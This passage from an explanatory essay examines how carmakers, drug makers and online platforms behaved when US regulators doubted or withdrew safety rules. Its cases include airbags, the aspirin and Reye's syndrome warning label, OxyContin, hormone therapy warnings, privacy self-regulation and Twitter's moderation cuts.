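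Among American companies, the withdrawal had a clearer effect on automatic belts than on airbags. GM had said that a prompt withdrawal would let it avoid most of a planned $285 million investment in the belts. This fits the prediction that companies drop a safeguard most readily before they have paid for it. The withdrawal also hurt airbag makers, whose industry was close to disappearing without orders from carmakers.

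Peck tried to prevent that. Although he had ended the requirement, he was also the airbag's most active promoter, and he insisted that airbags worked and that he could get them into cars without a mandate. Just after announcing the withdrawal, he telephoned the large American carmakers, and soon afterward he flew to Europe to persuade Mercedes-Benz. Ford, which still had a mothballed pilot plant, worked out a plan with NHTSA for the government to buy 5,000 compact cars with driver airbags, and announced in April 1984 that it would supply them. NHTSA also paid for kits to fit airbags to as many as 500 police cars. These numbers were small, but the projects kept engineers and suppliers at work.

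### Why airbags came back ahead of the deadline

In July 1984 Transportation Secretary Elizabeth Dole required carmakers to put passive restraints in 10% of their 1987 models, 25% of their 1988 models, 40% of their 1989 models and all of their 1990 models. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population passed sufficiently strict seat belt laws by April 1989.

The carmakers responded by founding Traffic Safety Now, a group that lobbied states for seat belt laws. Insurers and safety groups also supported such laws, but worked to ensure that each one failed at least one of Dole's criteria so that it would not count toward cancelling the rule. California's law provided for its own repeal if the department counted it. The rule and many of the state laws survived. Belt use in NHTSA's survey of 19 cities rose from about 11% in 1979 to 42% in 1987.

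Carmakers could still comply with automatic belts. Several chose airbags anyway, for a mixture of reasons:

- Ford expected lawsuits and a bad name if it didn't protect its customers. Its safety director, Roger Maugh, said the company had concluded that unrestrained occupants would leave it "forever" exposed to litigation.
- Ford's marketing staff thought that safety would support the company's advertising about quality. At Mercedes-Benz, too, engineers believed that airbags could sell cars if the company presented them as a supplement to ordinary belts.
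- NHTSA made airbags easier to introduce. At Ford's request it let a car count as compliant with an airbag for the driver and an ordinary belt for the front passenger, and in 1987 it extended this concession until September 1993. Ford said that without the extra time it could not solve the problems of passenger airbags while also redesigning every model.

Customer demand for airbags came last. By February 1987 Ford had sold only 749 of its Tempo and Topaz cars with airbags, and that May it cut the price of the option from $815 to $295. Stories then appeared of drivers who had walked away from terrible crashes. Iacocca, by then head of Chrysler, reversed his position on airbags in 1988 and advertised the change. More than 2.3 million new cars, or 27%, had driver airbags in 1990, and 91% of car models had them by 1994. Airbags also spread through northern Europe in the early 1990s, though no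 government required them.

The market might not have provided airbags without a rule. American companies cancelled them in 1980 and 1981, and committed to large numbers only after the 1984 rule forced them to install either airbags or another safeguard. Europeans were also buying a device that American regulation and government orders had helped to sustain. Once companies had to pay for one of the two safeguards, the airbag's extra cost was smaller and its appeal to customers mattered more.

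### How many lives were at stake?

NHTSA's forecast of the lives the rule would save each year fell as the politics changed, from 12,000 in 1977 to 9,000 in 1980, and then to between 750 and 7,500 when the agency reviewed the rule in 1981. The last drop mostly reflected the switch to detachable belts, not a lower opinion of airbags.

These forecasts were for a country where hardly anyone wore a seat belt, and the 1977 analysis assumed that only 20% of people in front seats would. As belt use rose, there were fewer unbelted people for airbags to save. NHTSA later estimated that frontal airbags saved about 50,000 lives in the US between 1987 and 2017. That is an average of about 1,600 a year, far below the early forecasts, although few cars had airbags in the first of those years. The benefit was still large enough to make the years of delay harmful. Mashaw and Harfst, in *From Command and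 Control to Collaboration and Deference*, a 2017 study of NHTSA's history, say that deferring to the industry's priorities and timetable "may well have cost lives".

The carmakers were right about one danger. When GM warned in 1979 that airbags could hurt children sitting too close, Claybrook, an official who strongly favored airbags, played down the risk. She replied that the scope of the problem was "very narrow", even if GM's evidence was valid. In the 1990s passenger airbags did kill children and small adults, and in 1997 regulators approved less powerful ones. Those deaths make Ford's decision to start with driver airbags while it worked on the passenger side look more reasonable than its critics thought at the time.

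### The bumper rollback

Bumper rules were mostly about repair bills. In the 1971 meeting, Iacocca called the problem "parking lot damage" and said that transportation officials themselves disliked the fuss over it because it drew attention from saving lives. He complained that a stronger bumper would cost $50 and give the customer $13 in value, but he had just described the $13 as a yearly figure. If it was yearly, the bumper would have paid for itself in about four years.

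Safety advocates were divided over how much bumpers mattered. In 1980 Claybrook helped negotiate a bill that would have made large carmakers offer airbags on at least one line of cars, in exchange for a later start to the passive restraint rule and a weaker bumper standard. The House rejected it by three votes that December. When she tried again, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader would not help because he thought the deal wasn't worth losing the bumper standard. Her side then lost both protections, at least for a while. NHTSA rescinded the passive restraint rule in 1981, and in 1982 it cut the speed at which bumpers had to withstand a collision from 5 to 2.5 miles per hour.

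NHTSA argued that lighter bumpers would save drivers more on car prices and fuel than they would add in repair costs. Its 1987 evaluation found that slightly higher repair costs had roughly offset the savings from cheaper bumpers. On that evidence, the rollback made little difference to car owners, and the stronger bumpers had not been the poor value NHTSA claimed, though they were not clearly good value either.

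Much less was at stake with bumpers than with airbags. Once the stricter bumper rule was gone, carmakers faced little pressure from customers or lawsuits to exceed the new minimum. Buyers who can't tell a strong bumper from a weak one in the showroom have little reason to pay for the stronger one, and a dented fender doesn't lead to a multimillion-dollar lawsuit.

### From rules to voluntary agreements

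The long fight over airbags changed how NHTSA worked. According to Mashaw and Harfst, the agency once forced carmakers to develop new technology but now mostly requires what they have already begun to install. It now also brokers voluntary agreements. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the change to defeats in court, hostile oversight and presidents who disliked regulation. They doubt that some of the newer rules add much to what companies would have done anyway.

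This approach worked fairly well for automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a driver fails to react to a car ahead. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the US market promised to make it standard on nearly all their light vehicles by September 2022. NHTSA said this would be three years faster than making a rule. Most met the deadline.

In this case officials accepted that the harm was real and that the remedy worked, and they could still have written a rule if the companies had refused. The agreement included almost the whole industry, so no company had to fear that a rival would save money by staying out. The braking systems already existed, and they don't annoy the driver on every trip as the interlock did. A voluntary promise on airbags in 1981 would have had only one of these advantages, a working technology.

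The promise was also modest, since a system could qualify by slowing the car somewhat in tests at 12 and 25 miles per hour. NHTSA's 2024 rule required cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to brake for pedestrians, including in the dark, and it gave carmakers until September 2029. The pledge put basic systems into cars quickly, but the companies volunteered for much less than regulators eventually required, as economic theories of self-regulation would predict.

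In June 2025, NHTSA eased a rule, in place since 2021, that requires companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems. It gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and it stopped requiring them to report a driver-assistance crash just because a vehicle needed towing. NHTSA did not say that such crashes were harmless, and it still collects reports of deaths and serious injuries. But the change makes company behavior harder to judge, since a drop in reported crashes after June 2025 could come from safer cars or from the narrower reporting rule.

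## What did drug makers do when officials doubted a medicine's danger?

Aspirin makers sold bottles without a warning for more than two years after health officials dropped a plan to require one. They spent part of that time trying to stop the government from warning parents in other ways. Carmakers could cite the price of airbags when they resisted them, but a warning on an aspirin bottle costs next to nothing to print.

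The warning concerned Reye's syndrome, which damages the brain and liver, usually in children who seem to be recovering from flu or chicken pox. It begins with heavy vomiting and can progress to convulsions, coma and death. In the late 1970s, doctors reported roughly 250 to 550 American cases a year to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), and 20 to 40% of the patients died. At the time, parents gave aspirin to as many as 70% of children with feverish respiratory infections.

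### What the studies found

Researchers in Arizona, Ohio and Michigan asked parents which medicines their children had taken. They compared children who had Reye's syndrome with "controls", similar children who had caught the same kind of infection but recovered normally. The Arizona results appeared in *Reye's syndrome and salicylate use*, the first Michigan results in *Aspirin as a Risk Factor in Reye's Syndrome* (1982) and the Ohio results in CDC's *Reye Syndrome* (1980). The table also includes two later studies designed to answer objections to the early ones. One is a federal pilot study, with figures from CDC's *Reye Syndrome Pilot Study*, and the other is *New epidemiologic evidence confirming that bias does not explain the aspirin/Reye's syndrome association*.

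| Study | Children with Reye's who had taken aspirin or a related drug | Controls who had |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | 7 of 7 | 8 of 16 |
| Michigan, 1979–80 | 24 of 25 | 34 of 46 |
| Ohio, 1978–80 | 95 of 98 | 114 of 160 |
| Federal pilot, 1984 | 28 of 30 | 23% to 59%, depending on how researchers chose the controls |
| Later study of bias | 88% of 24 | 17% of 48 |

Researchers estimated from the Ohio data that aspirin multiplied the risk by about 11, but the data covered so few children that the true figure could have been anywhere from 3 to 48. A second Michigan study, with 12 cases, found the same association.

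Critics reasonably objected that parents whose child had been in hospital might remember medicines better than parents whose child had a mild flu. The children who developed Reye's might also have been sicker from the start, or their parents might have given them aspirin for the first symptoms of Reye's itself. CDC could partly answer these objections. Better memory should have led the parents of children with Reye's to recall more of every medicine, but they reported less acetaminophen (sold as Tylenol) than the other parents did. In Ohio, fever did not account for the difference in aspirin use, and all 95 children had taken aspirin before the vomiting began.

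A warning made sense even to someone unsure whether aspirin was linked to Reye's syndrome. Acetaminophen seemed to reduce fever just as well, so a parent who switched would lose little if aspirin proved harmless. The industry's allies replied that publicity would cause panic, delay the diagnosis of Reye's and lead to overdoses of other drugs.

### The makers resisted before officials did

In November 1980 the CDC advised parents to use caution with aspirin, and a year later its outside experts recommended not giving it to children with chicken pox or presumed flu. By then, federal health officials accepted, or nearly accepted, that aspirin could harm these children.

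In January 1982, two drug makers urged the CDC to make no "premature statements", according to an internal agency memo that Wolfe (1982) made public in *Statement by Sidney M. Wolfe, M.D.* They wanted the agency to wait until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had acted, or until the states released their raw data or someone did better studies. Wolfe ran the Health Research Group, a consumer organization that campaigned for the warning label.

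That same month, three representatives of Schering-Plough, which made St. Joseph's Aspirin for Children, visited the American Academy of Pediatrics hours before its newsletter went to press. The Los Angeles Times' *Aspirin-Reye's Chronology* quotes the academy's director as saying they threatened "a very serious lawsuit" over an item about Reye's syndrome. He pulled the item, but sent members a special advisory the next month. In March the company wrote to thousands of pediatricians, saying they should "feel confident" in continuing to recommend aspirin for fever.

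Children's aspirin accounted for only about $50 million of the $721 million Americans spent on aspirin products in 1980. The makers may have worried more about the other 93% of sales. Soumerai, Ross-Degnan and Kahn (1992), in *Effects of Professional and Media Warnings About the Association Between Aspirin Use*, think a key concern was that frightened adults would stop taking aspirin too. If so, the warning was cheap to print but could have cost the companies a lot in sales, and we have to include those lost sales in its cost when we apply the prediction that companies keep very cheap safeguards.

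### Who stopped the label?

On June 4, 1982, Health Secretary Richard Schweiker announced that he would require a warning on aspirin. On November 18 he withdrew the plan and called for new studies, though accounts differ on why.

One account blames the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviewed new regulations for the Reagan administration. Schweiker signed the proposed rule in September, but OMB's review held up its publication. The head of the Aspirin Foundation, the makers' trade group, took his complaint to James Tozzi, an OMB official. Tozzi later said he checked the complaint with an outside scientist and then told the FDA, "You have not made your case." He called this the best decision he ever made, procedurally. The Center for Effective Government's *OMB Puts Children's Health at Risk with Data Quality Act* also says OMB sent the proposal back because it was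 dissatisfied with the evidence.

Schweiker cited the American Academy of Pediatrics. In June the academy's infectious disease committee had found a "high probability" that aspirin contributed to Reye's syndrome. But on November 8 the academy's executive board asked for the label to be delayed until the evidence was more conclusive. Judge Wright (1984), in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Commissioner, Food & Drug Administration*, found signs of strong pressure on the academy from the Committee on the Care of Children, a group of pediatricians funded by Schering-Plough and by Sterling Drug, the maker of Bayer aspirin. The infectious disease committee's chairman and former chairman resigned over the board's statement, and the former chairman complained that the board had decided "in cursory fashion".

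These accounts can both be true. OMB kept the rule from being published for weeks, and the academy then gave Schweiker a medical reason to drop it. Either might have been enough to stop the rule. Soumerai and colleagues also cite the influence of a House committee chairman, who implied that the department was moving too fast.

The makers lobbied on both fronts, so their opposition was partly a cause of the official doubt, not simply a response to it. But doubters were not necessarily acting for the makers. Many doctors had prescribed aspirin for fever throughout their careers and, as the CDC acknowledged in 1997, did not readily accept that it could contribute to a fatal illness.

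### Two years without a warning

The government's doubt was also partial. The FDA withdrew the label but continued to tell parents and doctors about the risk, and sent 673,000 brochures to pharmacies and physicians. It argued that evidence could be strong enough to justify public education but too weak to justify a label.

The makers added no warnings in this period, and some labels still recommended aspirin for flu. In November 1982 the Committee on the Care of Children, an ally of the makers, asked a federal court to block the education campaign, and lost. In October 1983, after aspirin representatives met with health officials, the department stopped about half a million pamphlets from going to 4,200 supermarkets. According to Public Citizen's *Reagan Administration Bans Educational Materials Warning Parents About Aspirin & Reye Syndrome* (1983), the department also cancelled an announcement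 meant for 5,000 radio stations. The pamphlets had cost $18,000 to print.

Within a month the FDA had a new version of the pamphlet. Where the old one said that many medical experts agreed the apparent link "cannot be ignored", the new one said that some experts had questioned the studies. Its answer to whether parents should avoid giving aspirin to children with flu symptoms began with "Not necessarily."

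The committee also wrote to television stations, demanding equal time if they ran the government's messages. In 1984 it distributed its own announcement, telling parents that "no medication has been proven to cause Reye's". Federal health agencies called the announcement seriously misleading.

The industry reacted differently to a harm that nobody doubted. In the fall of 1982, someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and killed seven people in the Chicago area. That November, the same month Schweiker withdrew the aspirin label, the FDA ordered tamper-resistant packaging for over-the-counter medicines, with the industry's support. The new packaging cost far more than a printed warning. The industry's support fits the idea that companies do more about accepted harms than doubted ones. But sales could explain it just as well, because sealed bottles reassured customers, while a Reye's warning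 would have sent some of them to a competitor.

### From a voluntary label to a mandatory one

In July 1984 the appeals court declined to order a label but told a lower court to decide whether the FDA had delayed unreasonably. Judge Wright wrote that all the scientific evidence in the record pointed to a link.

Results then came in from the federal pilot study of 29 cases and 143 controls. The controls were drawn from emergency rooms, hospital wards, schools and random telephone calls so that no single selection method could produce the result. CDC's *Reye Syndrome* report of January 1985 puts aspirin use at 97% among the cases and between 23% and 59% in the four control groups. (CDC later added a thirtieth patient, who had not taken aspirin.) The Institute of Medicine, which advised on the study, urged the government to protect the public without waiting for the full study.

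The next day, January 9, Schweiker's successor, Margaret Heckler, asked manufacturers to add a warning voluntarily and to stop recommending aspirin for children's flu. Schering-Plough, which had threatened the pediatricians three years earlier, was the first to respond. The Aspirin Foundation's members also agreed but did not finish relabeling until the end of August. Their label told parents to consult a doctor before giving aspirin to children with chicken pox or flu but did not mention Reye's syndrome. The foundation's president, Joseph White, said the companies had disagreed about the effect of printing something "that wasn't true". He had earlier told the *Boston Globe* that they accepted labels partly to "get some people off the backs of the industry".

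The new label reached stores slowly. FDA's *Aspirin Relabeled* (1985) reports that 9% of the children's aspirin on store shelves had it in July, and 58% in early October. In March, Wolfe's group telephoned 53 drugstores in 31 states and found that none had aspirin with the new label and only 17 had a warning poster. Many of those posters came from the pharmacists' association, not the makers. Wolfe called the program a "cruel disaster". His survey was too early to judge the makers' final compliance, but it shows that the voluntary program missed that winter's flu season.

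Heckler's request also left out retailers and distributors that sold aspirin under their own brands. The FDA had to write to them separately, according to Pink Sheet's *Reye's Syndrome/Aspirin Warning Use by Private Retailers*.

Late in 1985, aspirin makers agreed to a mandatory label that named Reye's syndrome. The Los Angeles Times article *'Agreement in Principle' Reached on Aspirin Label Telling of Reye's Syndrome* notes that the House was considering a tougher bill, which would have required a boxed warning and stickers on bottles within 30 days. The negotiated rule took effect in mid-1986 and would have expired after two years, but the FDA made it permanent in 1988.

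The makers therefore gave in when a rule again looked likely, as the cost model predicts. But the scientific evidence had also grown stronger, so it is hard to say which persuaded them. Schering-Plough, at least, was not fully convinced by the evidence, since it told the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1985, after adding its own warning, that the pilot study might be seriously flawed. In November 1986, White still wanted the full federal study to continue until it had 200 cases. The disease had become so rare by then that the chief researcher expected to need at least six years to find even 100.

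### How much did the missing label matter?

*Reye's Syndrome in the United States from 1981 Through 1997* (Belay, Bresee and colleagues, 1999) reports that cases fell from 555 in 1980 to an average of just under 100 a year in 1985 and 1986, and never exceeded 36 a year from 1987 to 1997. Most of the decline came before the mandatory label.

To find out why, Soumerai and colleagues counted articles about aspirin and Reye's in medical journals, magazines and four national newspapers, and compared them with the yearly rate of the disease. The popular press published almost nothing about the link in 1979 and 1980, but ran more than 30 articles in 1982. The rate of Reye's fell to its lowest yet that year, stayed there for three years, and fell again after a second burst of coverage in 1985. The press also covered the fights over the label, so the makers' resistance probably helped to spread the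 warning. Yearly totals can't prove that the articles caused the decline, but purchases of children's aspirin fell too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reye's Syndrome Cases Decline Sharply*.

The publicity did not reach everyone equally. Between 1981 and 1984, cases fell only among children under 10. Among 10- to 19-year-olds, they rose in 1984, a bad flu year. Teenagers often take medicine without asking a parent, so a warning on the bottle would have mattered most for them.

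Estimates of the deaths caused by the delay are rough. Wolfe told Congress in March 1985 that more than 610 children had developed Reye's since the start of 1982 and that 175 had died. The Center for Effective Government counts nearly 200 deaths over four years. In *Doubt Is Their Product*, a book about how industries dispute scientific evidence, Michaels (2008) writes that "hundreds" died but gives no method. The first two death counts cover everyone who died of Reye's, including children whom a label would not have saved.

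The voluntary labels of 1985 took about nine months to appear on most children's aspirin. At that pace, a label ordered in the fall of 1982 would have been common by the second half of 1983. Doctors reported about 280 cases between December 1983 and the fall of 1985, when the voluntary labels spread, and at the usual death rates around 80 of those children died. A label would have saved only some of them, because many parents had already heard the warning, but unreported cases would raise the figure. The lack of a label therefore probably led to tens of deaths rather than hundreds, though stopping the pamphlets may have led to more deaths than that.

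All these estimates assume that aspirin was to blame. The historian Mark Largent calls that question murky, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book on the controversy, *Keep Out of Reach of Children*. He points out that Reye's also disappeared in countries where people had never used much aspirin. Some early cases may have been inherited metabolic disorders that doctors could not yet distinguish from Reye's. But repeated studies found the association, including the one designed to exclude the main kinds of bias, and cases in Britain also fell after a warning there in 1986. The doubts of 1982 were scientifically defensible, but they were a weaker reason to withhold a warning when a substitute was readily available.

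### OxyContin and a sentence on the label

Unlike aspirin makers, who had to persuade officials to doubt a harm, Purdue Pharma had the regulator's reassurance from the start. When the FDA approved OxyContin, a slow-release tablet of the opioid oxycodone, in December 1995, the label said that delayed absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug". No clinical study had shown this. The theory was that people who misuse opioids want a fast high, which a slow-release tablet would not give them.

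Crushing an OxyContin tablet bypassed its slow-release mechanism. *The Promotion and Marketing of OxyContin* (Van Zee, 2009) reports that Purdue's own tests in 1995 extracted 68% of the oxycodone from a crushed tablet. The company nevertheless trained its sales representatives to say that the risk of addiction was below 1%. Sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to almost $1.1 billion in 2000.

The FDA's sentence on the label said only that slow absorption was believed to reduce abuse. This was a mild form of official skepticism, but it was commercially valuable because a salesperson could show it to a doctor. It doesn't excuse Purdue's marketing, which went further. In 2007 a Purdue affiliate pleaded guilty to misbranding and admitted that some employees had promoted OxyContin as less addictive and less prone to abuse than other painkillers, with the intent to defraud or mislead.

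By 2001 officials had accepted the harm. Purdue suspended shipments of its strongest tablet that May, and in July the FDA removed the sentence and added a boxed warning, the most prominent kind a US medicine can carry. In 2003 Congress's auditors reported that FDA officials had not expected crushing to become widespread.

Purdue did not release a tablet that was hard to crush until August 2010. Developing one took time, but money also affected the timing. Patents on the original tablet were due to expire in 2013, and in April of that year the FDA refused to accept generic copies of it because it was easier to abuse. The safer tablet therefore helped protect Purdue's sales from generic competition, in addition to protecting customers.

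The new tablet reduced misuse of OxyContin, but by then many people were already dependent on opioids, so it probably did less good than it would have in 1996. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, found that heroin deaths afterward rose most in states where OxyContin misuse had been most common.

### Hormone therapy, where the doubt may be right

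In November 2025 the FDA began removing boxed warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from hormone treatments for menopause. Officials said these warnings had exaggerated the danger and frightened women away from a useful treatment. The agency kept the boxed warning about cancer of the uterine lining on estrogen-only products that act on the whole body.

The warnings dated from 2003 and rested mainly on the Women's Health Initiative, a large set of randomized trials. In one, researchers gave 16,608 women either a placebo or a pill combining estrogen with a progestin, a second hormone that protects the uterus. They stopped the trial early, in 2002. For every 10,000 women who took the pill for a year, there were about eight more breast cancers, eight more strokes and seven more cases of coronary heart disease, and five fewer hip fractures. A companion study of women aged 65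 and over found that the combination roughly doubled the risk of dementia.

The case for removing the warnings is strongest for low-dose vaginal products, which carried much the same boxed warning as the pills. They put very little estrogen into the bloodstream, and large observational studies have not linked them to the harms it lists. Age also matters, because women in the combined trial were 63 on average, while most women who seek treatment for hot flashes are about ten years younger and start with a much lower risk of heart disease and stroke. The type of hormone matters as well. In the estrogen-only trial, women who took the hormone later had fewer breast cancers than those who took a placebo.

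Critics argue that officials went from correcting an exaggerated risk to exaggerating the benefits. The FDA said that hormone therapy started within ten years of menopause could cut heart disease by as much as half and Alzheimer's disease by 35%. Figures like these come largely from observational studies, in which the women who choose hormones tend to be healthier and richer than those who don't. In 2022 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an independent panel, recommended against taking hormones to prevent chronic disease. Longer follow-up of women who took the combined pill has also continued to show more breast cancer. Critics also objected that the FDA had relied on a panel it convened in July 2025 instead of a formal advisory committee.

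Drug makers went along with the change and submitted revised labels, the first of which the FDA approved in February 2026. Their compliance is weak evidence of what they would have done by choice, because the FDA had asked them to remove the boxed warning and must approve any change to one. They also had an obvious commercial reason to agree. Better evidence will come from decisions they still control, such as how they describe the risk of breast cancer in advertisements and whether they pay for long-term studies of the newer products, which the original trials did not test.

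## What did online platforms do when Washington lost interest in privacy and turned against misinformation work?

An American website can usually rewrite its privacy policy or content rules overnight, whereas a drug maker needs the FDA's approval to change a boxed warning. Platforms can therefore react quickly when officials change their minds, as officials in Washington have done twice. In 2001 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, stopped asking Congress for an online privacy law. Starting in 2023, Republicans in Congress attacked platforms' work against misinformation (false or misleading content), and in 2025 their party took over the agencies that could punish companies for that work.

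### Privacy programs under the threat of a law

In 1998 the FTC surveyed commercial websites and found that 92% collected personal information but only 14% disclosed anything about how they handled it. The agency asked Congress to protect children's data, which Congress did that year, and gave the industry more time to protect everyone else's.

Most sites soon posted a privacy notice, but many promised little in it. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reviewed 335 randomly chosen sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. In the random group, 88% posted some privacy disclosure. But only 20% of the random sites that collected personal information followed, at least partly, all four practices the FTC wanted: telling visitors what the site collects, giving them a choice over its use, letting them see and correct their data, and keeping it secure. Among the busiest sites, 42% did. About 8% of the random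 sites displayed a seal from a program that monitors its members' privacy practices.

The commissioners voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of position unwarranted.

Companies had been trying to prevent a privacy law since 1997. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011), a history for the World Privacy Forum, traces five industry programs from these years.

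| Program | Began | Early size | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual Reference Services Group, for companies that sell information about people | 1997 | 14 companies | Announced its closure in September 2001 |
| Online Privacy Alliance | 1998 | More than 60 companies and associations | Little or no activity after 2001 |
| BBBOnline Privacy Program | 1998 | 244 companies by 2000 | Stopped taking applications in 2007 |
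| Network Advertising Initiative (NAI) | 1999 | 12 members in 2000 | Two full members in 2002 and 2003, new rules in 2008 |
| Privacy Leadership Initiative | 2000 | A group including IBM, Ford and AT&T | Handed its work to others in 2002 |

The Privacy Leadership Initiative started a month after the FTC asked for a law, and in 2001 it announced a $30 million to $40 million campaign to show consumers how to protect themselves. The Individual Reference Services Group closed. Gellman and Dixon cite reports from the time that its members no longer felt threatened by legislation and didn't want to keep paying for an expensive program. The group's lawyer said its rules were no longer needed because the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act now regulated the members' information, but that law had passed almost two years earlier and covers financial institutions, which the members were not.

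BBBOnline, run by the Better Business Bureau system, was the strictest of the five. It verified members' practices independently, handled complaints and published statistics on them. It outlived most of the others, but Gellman and Dixon suspect its demands put many companies off.

### Why the FTC changed course

Timothy Muris, the FTC's new chairman, dropped the call for legislation in October 2001. In *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference* (Muris, 2001), he called consumers' concerns "real and legitimate" and said the consequences that worried people most were stalking, identity theft and unwanted calls. He objected mainly to the remedy. Banks had just mailed out what he called "a blizzard of barely comprehensible privacy notices" under Gramm-Leach-Bliley, and he wanted to learn from that experience first. He also saw no reason to regulate websites more strictly than shops, and wanted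 better figures on costs now that the internet was growing more slowly.

Muris promised "more law enforcement, not more laws". He planned to raise the FTC's privacy resources by 50%, proposed a national do-not-call list and said the agency would check whether companies kept their privacy promises. His colleague Sheila Anthony objected in her *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* (2001) that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself.

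Privacy therefore remained an accepted harm while the threat of a new law faded. Like the airbag case, this is mostly evidence about the effect of a weaker threat of regulation, not of official doubt about the harm. A side effect of Muris's plan was that companies could stay out of trouble by promising less, because the agency would punish broken promises but not require companies to make any.

### Did the threat fade, or did the industry go bust?

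Gellman and Dixon think the programs were for show and ended once regulators lost interest. They are privacy advocates, and two of their choices favor that conclusion. They define any program that disappeared as a failure, and they leave out TRUSTe, a large seal program that survived, because it had changed so much that they thought it needed separate treatment.

The NAI is a better case for a close test, because the World Privacy Forum's *The National Advertising Initiative* reconstructs the NAI's membership from archived web pages. The members were advertising networks, which follow people across many websites to choose which ads to show them. The NAI's main safeguard was an "opt-out cookie", a small file in a person's browser that signaled the networks not to target that person. Clearing the browser's cookies also deleted the opt-out.

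| Date | Full members | Associate members |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 12 | 0 |
| November 2001 | 5, one of them suspended | 0 |
| November 2002 | 2 | 3 |
| November 2003 | 2 | 2 |
| November 2004 | 4 | 2 |
| November 2005 | 7 | 17 |
| November 2006 | 8 | 17 |
| August 2007 | 10 | 0 |

The market explains the changes in membership better than the FTC does. Most of the fall had happened by November 2001, only a month after Muris's speech, though companies may have guessed his views when he took office that June. In ClickZ's *NAI to Develop "Web Bug" Standard*, the privacy advocate Jason Catlett says that most of the missing members had gone out of business or been bought by DoubleClick, the largest network. The FTC's *Self-Regulatory Principles For Online Behavioral Advertising* (2009) also attributes a dramatic drop in the number of networks to the dot-com crash. Membership began to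 grow again in 2004, two years before the FTC returned to the subject. Online advertising sales rose from $6 billion in 2002 to more than $16.6 billion in 2006.

The crash doesn't explain how the remaining NAI members behaved. The network 24/7 survived it, but by 2002 had moved from full to associate membership, which did not require full compliance with the rules. TRUSTe, which handled complaints for the NAI, published less and less about them and stopped reporting on them separately in 2006, when the industry was booming. Gellman and Dixon found no evidence that anyone had carried out the audits the rules required.

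The NAI rewrote its rules only after the FTC returned to the issue. The agency held hearings in November 2006 and a public meeting a year later, and its staff proposed principles for the industry in December 2007. The NAI published a draft in April 2008 and final rules that December. The draft would have banned using some sensitive information, including information about children, to target ads, but the final version allowed it with consent. Google and Yahoo announced new ways to opt out of targeted ads the same year, and both shortened how long they kept search or tracking data.

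In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Pamela Jones Harbour*, Harbour (2009), an FTC commissioner, drew the same connection as Gellman and Dixon. She wrote that the industry had taken its eyes "off the ball" until a consumer complaint in 2006 revived the agency's interest and, as a result, the industry's. She cited the World Privacy Forum's work, so her account isn't independent evidence, but the dates support it. Official pressure seems to have affected how seriously the networks took their own rules, while the economy seems to have affected how many networks there were.

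### Some gains lasted without the programs

While the programs declined, websites' privacy practices improved by several measures. In December 2001 the accounting firm Ernst & Young repeated the FTC's survey for the Progress and Freedom Foundation, a think tank. International Information Programs' *Web Survey Finds Decline in Collection of Private Information* (2002) reports the results.

| Share of websites that | Busiest sites, 2000 | Busiest sites, 2001 | Random sites, 2000 | Random sites, 2001 |
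|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected personal details besides email addresses | 96% | 84% | 87% | 74% |
| Let other companies track visitors with cookies | 78% | 48% | 57% | 25% |

The share of the busiest sites that gave visitors a choice about sharing their data with other companies also rose, from 77% to 93%.

The foundation opposed new privacy laws, and CBS News' *Internet Privacy Improves A Bit* lists AOL Time Warner, IBM and Intel among its supporters. Still, it designed the survey to be comparable with the FTC's and had an outside firm do the counting. The survey's timing is a bigger problem. It came only two months after Muris's speech, so it mostly captures how sites behaved under the earlier threat and during the crash. Tracking probably fell in large part because companies that did it had failed.

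Better evidence of what lasted comes from a much later study, Marotta-Wurgler's *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies* (2016), which examined 249 policies from seven kinds of online business. By then, almost all commercial websites posted a privacy policy, although no general federal law required one. But only 27% of the policies in her sample claimed to follow any outside standard. The most popular standard was an agreement between the US and the European Union, and almost all the companies that claimed to follow it failed to meet even half of its requirements.

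Customers seem to have had more influence than the codes. None of the pornography sites claimed any certification, yet they gave clearer notice than other sites and shared less data, presumably because their visitors care a great deal about discretion. Cloud storage companies promised the strongest security.

Posting a privacy policy is also inexpensive, and California has required it since 2004, so the survival of the practice fits the prediction that companies keep safeguards that are inexpensive or required by state law. Its survival doesn't prove that customers got much protection. *A Longitudinal Assessment of Online Privacy Notice Readability* (Milne, Culnan and Greene, 2006) compared 312 notices at two points in time and found that they had become longer and harder to read.

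Some companies did build serious privacy departments. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed chief privacy officers about how their companies managed privacy. Marotta-Wurgler cites Bamberger and Mulligan's view that the private sector had fully embraced privacy protection. However, they interviewed officers whose peers had named them as industry leaders, so their account describes the best departments better than the typical one.

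### The first cuts to moderation

Facebook (now Meta) started working with outside fact-checkers in December 2016. During the pandemic, platforms also removed false claims about COVID-19 and vaccines, and Biden administration officials pressed them to remove more. The White House still treated misinformation as a serious harm when mass layoffs began at the platforms in late 2022.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, which he later renamed X, in October 2022. By his own account, he had cut its staff from just under 8,000 to about 1,500 by the following April. According to figures the company gave Australia's online safety regulator, the number of people working in trust and safety, who write and enforce rules against abuse, fell by 30% between the takeover and May 2023, from 4,062 to 2,849. Most of these workers were contractors. Among Twitter's own employees, the number of content moderators fell by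 52%, from 107 to 51, and trust and safety engineers by 80%, from 279 to 55.

By these figures, Musk cut safety engineers at about the same rate as Twitter's staff overall, and employed moderators at a lower rate. He also changed what the remaining staff enforced. In November 2022 Twitter stopped enforcing its policy against COVID misinformation, and it restored thousands of banned accounts.

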